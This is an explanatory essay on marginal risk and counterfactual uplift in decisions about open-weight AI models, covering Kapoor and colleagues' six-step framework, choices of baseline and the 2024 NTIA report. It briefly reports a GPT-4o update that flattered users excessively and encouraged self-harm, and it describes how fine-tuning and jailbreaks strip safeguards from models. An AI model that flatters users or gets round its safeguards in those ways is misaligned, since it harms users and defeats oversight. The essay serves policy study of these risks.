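# Marginal risk and counterfactual uplift in decisions about open-weight AI models

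## What it means to judge a model by the risk it adds

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat website or a paid connection for other software. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI have all published open-weight models, and as these models improve, researchers worry that they could help with cyberattacks, fraud or biological weapons. Many researchers, companies and governments hold that the decision to publish a model should depend on its marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds to what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, did much to shape the current form of this standard.

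### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, the developer runs many examples through the model and adjusts these numbers until the outputs serve the developer's aims. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, so these releases are usually not open source in the software sense.

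A user who has a copy of a model can change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further to change its behaviour or skills. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported in 2024 that such customization typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new model. Some people use fine-tuning to teach a model a neglected language, while others use it to remove safeguards, the measures against misuse that include refusals, filters, monitoring and the closing of accounts. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. Filters that run outside the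 model are even easier to defeat, because the user can leave them out.

Open weights also let people use a model privately. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company, but a criminal can hide requests in the same way. The provider of a closed model can watch for patterns of abuse, limit how many requests a customer makes and close accounts, while the developer of an open-weight model by default cannot see what people do with their copies.

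Finally, a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already released. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month at the time of their paper. Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who already has the file can keep it and pass it on.

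These differences have limits. Users of closed models also get round refusals with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks, and some have stripped safeguards through the fine-tuning services that closed developers sell. The largest open-weight models, meanwhile, need expensive hardware and considerable skill to run or modify. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect the danger from the most capable open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, adds that one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version, after which ordinary users need no skill in modification.

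### Marginal risk and uplift

The definition is a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk under the baseline

Marginal risk compares the risk with a model's release to the risk without it. Both depend on the attackers, defenders and tools in the world at the time, so the same model can have a high marginal risk one year and a low one the next. Marginal risk can also be negative. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as the extent to which a release would "increase or decrease" a given risk. A release can decrease risk if defenders gain more from the model than attackers do, for instance by running it on their own systems to find security flaws.

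To see what a model could change, it helps to split the risk into parts:

expected yearly harm = number of people who try × their chance of success × harm per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides risk slightly more finely for nine kinds of cyberattack, counting the number of actors separately from how often each one tries in a year. A model can raise every factor. More people may try once a model supplies the skill they lacked, and each may try more often once it does the tedious work. Better advice raises the chance of success, and harm per success grows when a model lets attackers take on larger or better defended victims. In seven of the nine cases, the estimates showed more risk with the AI of 2025 than with little or no AI, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across the cases.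 Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which rest on the judgement of a few experts and of language models simulating experts. The structure is more useful than the figures because it shows how modest changes can multiply into a large one. A model that raised the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success by a fifth each would raise expected harm by almost three quarters (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73).

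The split also explains how an open release can add risk without adding ability. Suppose an open-weight model is exactly as good as a closed one. The new release doesn't make a person who succeeds with either model more capable, but people whom the closed provider would have refused or banned can now try as often as their hardware allows.

Counterfactual uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the next best means available. Not all researchers use "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI, that the UK's AI safety institute reserves it for help to bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for improvement from one version of a model to the next. An uplift figure therefore means little unless its author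 states who had access to what and whom they were compared with.

Uplift also differs from added risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biologists, biosecurity experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting to imagine an experiment in which novices with language models succeeded at basic virus-related laboratory tasks five times as often as novices with the internet alone (25% against 5%). Given that result, the median forecast probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecast risk roughly doubled in response to a fivefold difference in success rates, as one would expect if laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker needs to cause an outbreak.

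### Four baselines

Kapoor and colleagues measure marginal risk against older technology, closed models "or other relevant reference points". This wording leaves the baseline open, and four options recur in the debate.

One baseline is a world without modern AI, or a pre-AI baseline, in which people have search engines, textbooks and each other. Comparing a model with this baseline captures everything that AI has contributed. Analysts can estimate the baseline from past frequencies, incident reports and case studies, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends. Experimenters approximate it with a control group that has the internet but no AI, which has become harder to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, points out that search engines now have AI built in and AI-written text fills much of the web, so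 a group that only searches may get AI help anyway.

Another baseline is the set of closed models already on sale, and the comparison should cover their safeguards as well as their abilities. A closed model that could answer a dangerous question is a weaker alternative for an attacker if its provider reliably blocks the answer, and a strong one if a jailbreak gets past the block in an afternoon. Ignoring the safeguards makes the new release look safer than it is, while assuming they are perfect makes it look more dangerous than it is.

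The open-weight models that people have already downloaded form a third baseline. Nobody can withdraw them, so they will remain available whatever the developer of the next model decides. This is the most lenient comparison for a developer whose model is only slightly better than its predecessors. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to basing open-release decisions on this comparison, calling the practice "a slippery slope", because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The comparisons with closed and with open models both use a post-AI baseline, which includes the AI models already available.

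The last baseline is a hypothetical in which the developer offers the same model through an interface, where it can monitor use and shut accounts. This comparison isolates the decision to publish the weights, while the other three baselines mix that decision with the decision to build a more capable model. Kapoor and colleagues mention it as a possible comparison and note that it keeps analysts from assuming that closed releases are inherently safer, because they must also examine the closed version's safeguards.

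### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that some serious harm has a 1.0% chance of happening in a given year if people have only search engines. The closed models now on sale raise the chance to 1.6%, existing open-weight models raise it further to 1.9%, and a new open-weight release will raise it to 2.0%.

| Baseline | Risk under the baseline | Risk after the release | Added risk |
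|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 percentage points |
| Closed models | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Closed models and existing open-weight models | 1.9% | 2.0% | 0.1 percentage points |

A critic of the release can correctly say that the model belongs to a technology that has doubled the risk, from 1.0% to 2.0%. Its developer can also correctly say that the model raises the risk by about a twentieth, from 1.9% to 2.0%. But the 1.0-point increase includes the risk added by earlier models, and only 0.1 points would disappear if the developer kept the weights private and did not offer the model at all. Comparing open release with closed access to the same model also requires an estimate of the risk under closed access. If a closed version with good safeguards would leave the risk at 1.91%, publishing the weights adds 0.09 points. If users could easily get round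 the safeguards and the risk would reach 1.99% anyway, publishing the weights adds 0.01 points.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The rise from 1.9% to 2.0% is a proportional increase of about 5% and adds 0.1 percentage points. The same proportional increase in a harm with a 0.02% yearly chance would add about 0.001 percentage points, a hundredth as much.

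Estimates of this kind exist, but they are forecasts, not measurements. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose by 1.2 points to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if the leading models also had to stay closed and resist jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these forecasts, that ability adds 0.95 points of risk without the safeguards and 0.1 points with them. The experts judged the safeguards as a package, so the figures do not show how much of the fall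 comes from keeping weights closed.

### Why people adopted the standard, and what it leaves open

Testing a model without a baseline can be badly misleading. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of language models that produce accurate information about pathogens able to cause a pandemic. The output looks alarming on its own, but much of the same information is on the public internet and would stay there if the model were restricted. Assessing marginal risk separates the dangers a release adds from those that exist anyway, which helps identify cases where withholding the weights would make a difference. NTIA favored the comparison because it guards against stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks.

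There is also a practical reason to focus on added risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a difference in risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and past data are a poor guide to their absolute probability. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended the approach to NTIA in 2024, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" behind it.

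That consensus does not extend to which baseline to use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and whether a company may count its own earlier ones. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found developers using different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that a baseline fixed at a past date is consistent but may hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, whereas a baseline that moves with the market permits gradual "risk creep".

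The standard also doesn't determine how much added risk a society should accept, or for what benefit. Raising the annual probability of a harm by 0.1 percentage points means 100 more expected deaths a year if the harm would kill 100,000 people, but one more per century if it would kill ten. Tse and colleagues expect different actors to reach different conclusions about the same model, depending on their tolerance for risk and the benefits they see, and would let the limit vary with how well a society can withstand the harm. NTIA warned against inferring that an unsafe open model is acceptable because equally unsafe systems already exist. Limiting the risk added by each release would also not limit the total, and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* cautions that small increases over successive releases can compound into a large one.

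## The six-step framework of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

AI developers argued about the dangers of publishing models well before anyone framed the question as one of marginal risk. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of four language models. It worried mainly about mass-produced disinformation, so it published the models in stages, from smallest to largest, until November, and found no evidence of misuse during that time. Kapoor and colleagues, in a short history of the debate, describe later releases that went less smoothly. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights came out in August 2022, easily got round its filters against sexual content, and pornographic images, some resembling real people, soon spread online. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered to researchers under a non-commercial licence, leaked within days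 or weeks of release, and two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to raise concerns.

Kapoor and colleagues explain the need for their framework with a biology study they call "a cautionary tale". In October 2023, Gopal and colleagues at MIT examined what a malicious person could learn from an open language model about making a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. They argued that nobody can stop third parties from removing a published model's safeguards, and that preventing the spread of such weights therefore appeared necessary to avoid mass harm. Their premise about safeguards has held up well. But they did not check how much of the same information a person could find online, and when RAND and OpenAI made that comparison, neither found that people with language models did significantly better than people with the internet alone.

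They had started work before it appeared, with a workshop on open models in September 2023. In October President Biden instructed NTIA to report on the benefits and risks of open models. In December nine of the later authors and one colleague published a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), through Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). They wrote that marginal risk was the critical question, and that the evidence on it was "quite limited". The exceptions were sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, where the harm from open models was better documented. Even so, they objected to one proposed remedy, licensing models that take a lot of computing power to train, because the image generators behind these harms take far less.

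The full paper followed on 27 February 2024, with 25 authors from 16 organisations. Some authors worked at Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which publish or host open-weight models.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their steps from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system, how they would do it and what obstacles they would face. An analyst applies the steps to one kind of misuse at a time, such as phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away money or passwords.

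The analyst begins with threat identification, which means specifying the misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources. A lone fraudster who needs help writing emails poses a different problem from a state-sponsored group. Kapoor and colleagues complain that people who use broad labels such as "cybersecurity risk" often lump together finding software flaws and writing malware, which need separate analyses.

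The next step is to assess existing risk, the harm that would occur without open models. Criminals sent phishing emails long before language models could write them, so the analyst needs to know how common and costly these scams already are. The analyst also considers existing defences. Email providers scan messages and the network traffic of senders, operating systems warn users about malware, and the law may penalise other kinds of misuse.

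The analyst can then look for evidence of marginal risk. A model may only repeat information people already have, such as biological facts from Wikipedia. It may also add to a threat that existing defences handle well. For example, an email filter can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. A model is worrying when it makes a new harm possible or increases an old one beyond what defences can handle. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AI-generated child abuse images, which may overwhelm the police.

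In the next step, ease of defence, the analyst considers how defenders can respond after the release. They can improve their methods, sometimes with the same models, so a risk they can easily counter matters less than an equally large one with no remedy. In the last step, uncertainty and assumptions, the analyst states what the conclusion depends on, such as how quickly models will improve, how far the cost of running them will fall and how fast attackers will adapt.

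The steps on existing risk and existing defences describe the baseline for marginal risk, and the later steps estimate how much risk a model adds and how long that difference will last. The framework doesn't produce a number or set a limit on added risk, but it does lay out everything that has to happen before a model causes harm. Kapoor and colleagues point out that access to information may not be the main obstacle to making biological weapons, and that controls on later stages may do more good than restrictions on models.

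### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to review earlier research. For each of seven kinds of misuse, they picked one study that discussed openness and judged whether it covered each step fully, partly or not at all. They chose Hazell on spear phishing (scam emails tailored to the recipient), Seger and colleagues on cyberattacks, Musser on disinformation, Gopal and colleagues on biological weapons, Ovadya and Whittlestone on voice-cloning scams, Lakatos on altered intimate images, and Thiel and colleagues on child sexual abuse material.

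| Study | What the authors covered | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hazell | How low-skilled scammers could leave the writing to a language model | How well email services and operating systems already stop such scams, and whether open models get past them |
| Seger and colleagues | Malware in broad terms, and some defences, such as rewards for reporting flaws | Who the attackers are, how common malware attacks already are, and any comparison with the internet or closed models |
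| Musser | The fall in the cost of writing propaganda | The cost of distributing it, and whether it influences anyone |
| Gopal and colleagues | How an untrained person might obtain a pandemic pathogen | How someone could do this without AI, and whether the safeguards of closed models hold |
| Ovadya and Whittlestone | The attackers, possible release practices and the assumptions of the analysis | A full comparison with closed models and other technology |
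| Lakatos | The growing use of services that create such images, driven by open models | A comparison with closed models or Photoshop, and the existing legal and technical defences |
| Thiel and colleagues | All six steps | None |

Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues judged that four of those six did not cover the step on evidence of marginal risk and the other two covered it only in part. This helps to explain why the debate had been so heated. One researcher could be right that propaganda had become cheaper to write, and another could be right to reply that writing was never the expensive part.

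Only Thiel and colleagues covered every step. As a baseline, they found that less than 1% of the material on forums devoted to sharing child sexual abuse images was photorealistic and computer-generated. They then showed that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion models, whose watermarks users had disabled, and that moderators and police would have to search through ever more lifelike images to find real children. They also examined several defences and their shortcomings. Their analysis made a well-supported case that open models add risk, so the framework isn't just a way to dismiss risks.

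Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating the gaps as errors. An incomplete study may be entirely correct, but it cannot by itself show that open models increase the risk to society. Musser's cost estimates, for example, are useful to anyone who has separate evidence on whether propaganda works. Kapoor and colleagues' sample was also small and selected by the authors, so six out of seven is not an estimate of how common these gaps were in the literature.

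### Searching for flaws in software

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework in two analyses that they call preliminary. One concerned the automated search for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. Potential attackers range from single hackers to state-sponsored groups. They had an advantage before language models existed, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw while a defender must guard against all of them. They also had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free security-testing toolkit that can help automate the search. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build systems in layers so that a single flaw does not expose everything.

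In early 2024 the authors found little that open models added to this. They knew of no case in which a malicious user had automated the search for software flaws with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for the purpose, but it was unclear whether open models powered them. Closed models could give similar help. When the authors supplied code with a recently discovered flaw, both ChatGPT and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 spotted it. Providers that monitor how their models are used also can't easily tell attack from defence, because someone who checks code for flaws may be its owner.

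New defences looked promising too. Google had used language models to help a fuzzer test more of each program and to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low and that there were several ways to defend against it.

Part of the evidence was thin even then, because with open weights one would expect a lack of known cases whether misuse was rare or hidden. The conclusion also depended on the assumptions, listed in the final step, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

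The verdict described the models of early 2024 and is now out of date. Zhang notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns. In August 2026, the news outlet Semafor reported that, according to the UK's AI safety institute, the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Zhang also cites an early poll that suggests a growing consensus among experts that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. The list of assumptions is the most durable part of the analysis, because later readers can use it to see what to check.

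### Altered intimate images

The other analysis dealt with digitally altered sexual images of real people who have not consented. Their makers are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and they target people they know as well as public figures. They used Photoshop long before modern AI, and later face-swapping software. One Telegram bot produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The baseline risk was therefore already high, and the defences were weak because the software runs on ordinary devices and had spread widely. The remaining defence was control over distribution. Social media platforms can remove images, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.

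Kapoor and colleagues could document what open models had added in this case. Over two years, people had used them to create vast numbers of these images, and several incidents had caused clear harm. Unlike earlier tools, open image models let users fine-tune them to depict a specific person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, others need little skill to use it. Developers of closed image generators can block requests for such images, but users of open ones can easily bypass such blocks.

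The authors saw no feasible way to stop the models from spreading, as many of them run on a phone or a laptop. They recommended action against models built specifically for this purpose and against distribution of the images, but doubted that new laws would work well when people share images anonymously or through encrypted channels. Safeguards in future models would not help against the models already released. They concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk and that plausible defences were hard to find. This conclusion has held up better than their conclusion about software flaws. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material, a closely related harm.

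The two cases differ most in what defenders can do. A software company can run a model on its own code and fix the flaws it finds, while a person whose photographs are online has no comparable remedy. The choice of baseline also matters, because open image models as a group added a great deal to what Photoshop made possible, but another model of similar ability may add little.

### What the framework leaves out

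Kapoor and colleagues state that the framework is not a complete basis for release decisions. It includes no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, or to count what society loses if the developer keeps the model closed. Their paper discusses benefits elsewhere, including scientific research, competition and outside scrutiny of models, but none of the six steps covers them. NTIA later considered marginal risks and marginal benefits together.

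The framework also misses dangers that nobody has imagined, because the analysis begins with a named threat. An analyst can use it to identify where cooperation is needed, but not to bring that cooperation about. For example, to reduce the number of intimate images, developers of open models would need to work with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where people share image models.

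Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues also left out existential risk, mentioning in a footnote that some people expect open models to contribute to it through "speculative AI takeover scenarios". Their analysis always starts with a person who intends harm, so it does not cover harm that a model causes without one. Tse and colleagues widen the scope to accidents, such as fine-tuning that unintentionally weakens a model's safeguards. They also exclude loss of control over AI, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, but say they will add it if such evidence appears.

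### What later work keeps and changes

Marginal risk is still a central idea for researchers writing in 2026, and much of their work develops individual steps of the framework. Zhang, in a master's project at Tsinghua University, expands threat identification. Developers often don't say which attackers they have in mind, so Zhang proposes describing each attacker by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Analysts would fix this profile before testing the model, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. The choice of attacker can change the result. A model that helps a novice a great deal may offer a well-funded weapons programme nothing new, yet in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs". An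 estimate of expected harm also requires the number of attackers of each kind, which Zhang's profile does not include.

Casper and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote the 2024 paper, still consider it unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones. They concentrate on technical safeguards. Because anyone can alter published weights, the risk after a release depends on what attackers can turn the model into. An analyst should therefore measure modified versions of the model, and Casper and colleagues call for tampering evaluations, in which testers fine-tune or otherwise modify a model as an attacker would.

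Their findings are also relevant to ease of defence. When outside teams attacked models trained to resist tampering, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even if a defence lasts thousands of steps, an attacker may need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to overcome it. Removing dangerous material from the training data has worked better in some experiments, notably in biology, but a model that never learned the material can still use it if a user supplies it.

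Few developers report tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten leading open-weight language models from 2025 and found tampering evaluations for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, although other developers may have run tests without reporting them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposes, and most met none.

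Tse and colleagues propose that developers assess marginal risk by comparing each open release with existing tools and closed models, and repeat the relevant tests after any material change in the training data, later training methods, architecture, use of tools or manner of release. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that low marginal risk today might not last, but had not specified when to repeat an analysis. The triggers Tse and colleagues propose would not have caught the problem with the verdict on software flaws, because they cover changes to the developer's own model but not to the attackers and tools around it. For those changes, Tse and colleagues rely on a periodic review of whether growing capabilities have changed the appropriate threshold for release. They also write that most evaluations still lack systematic comparisons with existing tools and closed models, but their source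 is the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, so this may not describe practice in late 2026.

Tse and colleagues would also set precautions according to how a release compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would require the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, one that equals them would require standardised tests, and one well below them would require only light measures. This saves effort where a release changes little, but the standard moves each time a closed developer releases something stronger. An open-weight model of the same ability as before can then qualify for lighter treatment, although it is just as useful to an attacker. Tse and colleagues limit this problem with red lines in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and a developer whose model crosses one should suspend the release.

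In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) start from demonstrated safety instead of marginal risk. They propose several tiers of access, with open release only where credible evidence shows that the risks can be managed, and add that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. They differ from Kapoor and colleagues mainly in what they conclude when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues regard the added risk as unproven, while Özcan and colleagues regard the model as not yet fit for open release.

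The stricter rule is attractive when nobody can reverse a release, but it may require evidence that testers cannot provide. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If Krueger is right, a government that adopted the stricter rule would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and a comparison with the models people already have would be one of its few guides.

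## The 2024 NTIA report and the burden of proof

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) applied marginal risk to the question of whether the US government should restrict the publication of model weights. Section 4.6 of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Secretary of Commerce to consult companies, academics and civil society about powerful models whose weights anyone can download, and to report to the president on the models' risks and benefits and on suitable policy. NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comments in February 2024. It received 332, held two public events and published its report in July.

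The order covered "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. The minimum size excluded many smaller models, and NTIA acknowledged that size is an unreliable guide to ability. Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

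Some of the commenters who recommended marginal risk also used it to put the burden of proof on anyone who proposed a restriction. According to the notes to NTIA's *Background* chapter, GitHub said that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. BSA, a software industry group, wanted the government to consider specific policies only as it came to understand the marginal risk better.

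### Three comparisons at once

The conditions NTIA used to assess marginal risk were stricter than its short definition, because a risk had to exceed the risk from each of three alternatives. The table below applies these conditions to a hypothetical cyberattack, using invented figures. Suppose 100 people attempt the attack each year, and 60 would succeed with the help of a new open-weight model.

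| The risk must be greater than with | What does not count as marginal | Successes with this alternative | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Harm that open and closed models make equally likely | 45 | 15 |
| Other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models | Harm that people could do as easily without a large model | 20 | 40 |
| Weights already public | Harm that earlier open models already make possible | 57 | 3 |

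The new model passes every comparison, but its marginal risk is at most three successful attacks. The number could be smaller because attackers can choose among the alternatives. If one of those three attackers could also succeed with a closed model, only two successes would depend on the release. If the older open models already led to 60 successes, the new one would add no marginal risk, even though 40 more attacks would succeed than with search engines and smaller models.

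Altered intimate images, one of the best-documented harms from open models, are a real example of this effect. NTIA notes that people make these images with models well below ten billion parameters, and the weights of those models are already public. A new, larger open model that made similar images would therefore fail two of the comparisons. NTIA did not apply its conditions that rigidly and still listed such images among the harms to weigh.

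The strictness makes sense for decisions about weights because restricting them can prevent only the harm that future releases would add. NTIA says the comparison with published weights matters most for policies that restrict weights. It matters less for policies such as tighter control of dangerous materials, which could reduce harm from both old and new models.

NTIA warned that considering marginal risk "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because other systems are equally unsafe. It recommended managing the risks of both open and closed models, though perhaps by different means. This warning is hard to reconcile with the conditions. A model exactly as dangerous as those already public has no marginal risk by NTIA's measure, so the measure gives no reason to keep its weights private. If ten successive releases each added three successful attacks a year,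 each release would also look harmless on its own, though together they would add 30.

### Why NTIA advised against restrictions

NTIA found little firm evidence on the most serious risks. It wrote that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. The added risk of cyberattacks was unclear and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skills. NTIA thought phishing and similar deception might be the most significant cyber risk in the near term. It declined to say whether the marginal risks of open models outweighed their marginal benefits, because models were changing too quickly to extrapolate from current ones.

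NTIA found "not sufficient evidence" to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they would never be appropriate. The government still needed a default policy, and NTIA chose to leave publication unrestricted "at this time".

NTIA gave several reasons not to restrict open weights. Restrictions could slow research on safety and bias, and drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. They would achieve little if developers abroad kept publishing comparable weights. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers publishing weights. NTIA added that a ban would make it harder to gather evidence about open models. This last reason is weaker than it looks, because researchers could still study the models already public, and developers can give vetted researchers access to weights without publishing them, an option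 NTIA itself described.

NTIA also rejected a hands-off policy, which would have made it harder for the government to understand and prepare for the risks. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* presents monitoring as the middle course, in which the government would leave weights unrestricted while building the capacity to act quickly and keeping the option to restrict certain classes of models later.

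### Collect evidence, evaluate it, act

To collect evidence, the government would support research and encourage audits of AI models, or require audits where appropriate and where it had the authority. NTIA was especially interested in closed models that were ahead of open ones. Open models tend to reach similar abilities months or years later, so testing today's best closed model gives an early view of what anyone may later be able to download. NTIA also wanted criteria for which models should be tested before their weights became public, with the results published as far as possible.

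For each risk, officials would keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. The most important would be leading indicators, which warn of abilities that open models do not yet have. NTIA proposed tracking the abilities of the best closed models and how fast open and closed models improve relative to each other, for instance by comparing their results on complex tasks over time. It called the capability gap a "policymaking runway" because this is the time a government has to respond. Other indicators could concern society more than the models, such as how widely people use a system or how easily they can buy materials for a weapon.

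The government would consider intervening once an indicator crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It could require licences before release or forbid the publication of certain weights. It could also take measures that don't restrict the weights, such as improving email filters or limiting access to dangerous data.

NTIA illustrated the process with the example of a malicious person who uses AI to make a weapon. Officials would assess how much education that person needs and where the materials are sold. They might then consider restricting access to certain classes of models (including open-weight models), restricting access to specific materials, or placing security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models with certain kinds of data.

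| Source of the materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
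| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

NTIA offered the grid only to show how a decision might work, and left real thresholds to specialists. Testers would look at how much help the model adds, but unlike the three conditions, the grid bases its thresholds on who can make the weapon with that help. If a hobbyist can make it with easily available materials, officials would consider acting whether one model or ten had made this possible. These thresholds stay in place as the market advances, so they can catch a rise in total risk that a comparison with the latest models would miss.

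The plan depended on staff and expertise that the government did not have. NTIA wrote that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks from open-weight models, and much of its recommendation was about building that capacity.

### Who should have to prove what

NTIA acknowledged a serious weakness in waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already released, and their results give relatively little guidance about future ones. Without better research and monitoring, evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release, when nobody can recall the weights. For example, GLM-5.3's weights were already public when the research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026, on its *Open-weight models* tracking page, that the model could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks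 before users had received the update.

Leading indicators were meant to reduce this problem, since a dangerous ability would probably show up first in a closed model. They work only if somebody tests the closed model promptly and the government can act before an open model gains the same ability.

People who want proof before restriction have a reasonable case, because a ban hurts researchers and businesses immediately, while the harm it is meant to prevent might never have occurred. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, who also co-wrote the marginal-risk framework, and 16 others argued that governments should hold the risks behind any "highly committal" policy to a high evidentiary standard. They called for research on the marginal risk of AI for each way it might cause harm. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz went further,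 writing that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection in their book *AI Snake Oil*, arguing that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence mean little because nobody has past data to calibrate predictions about it.

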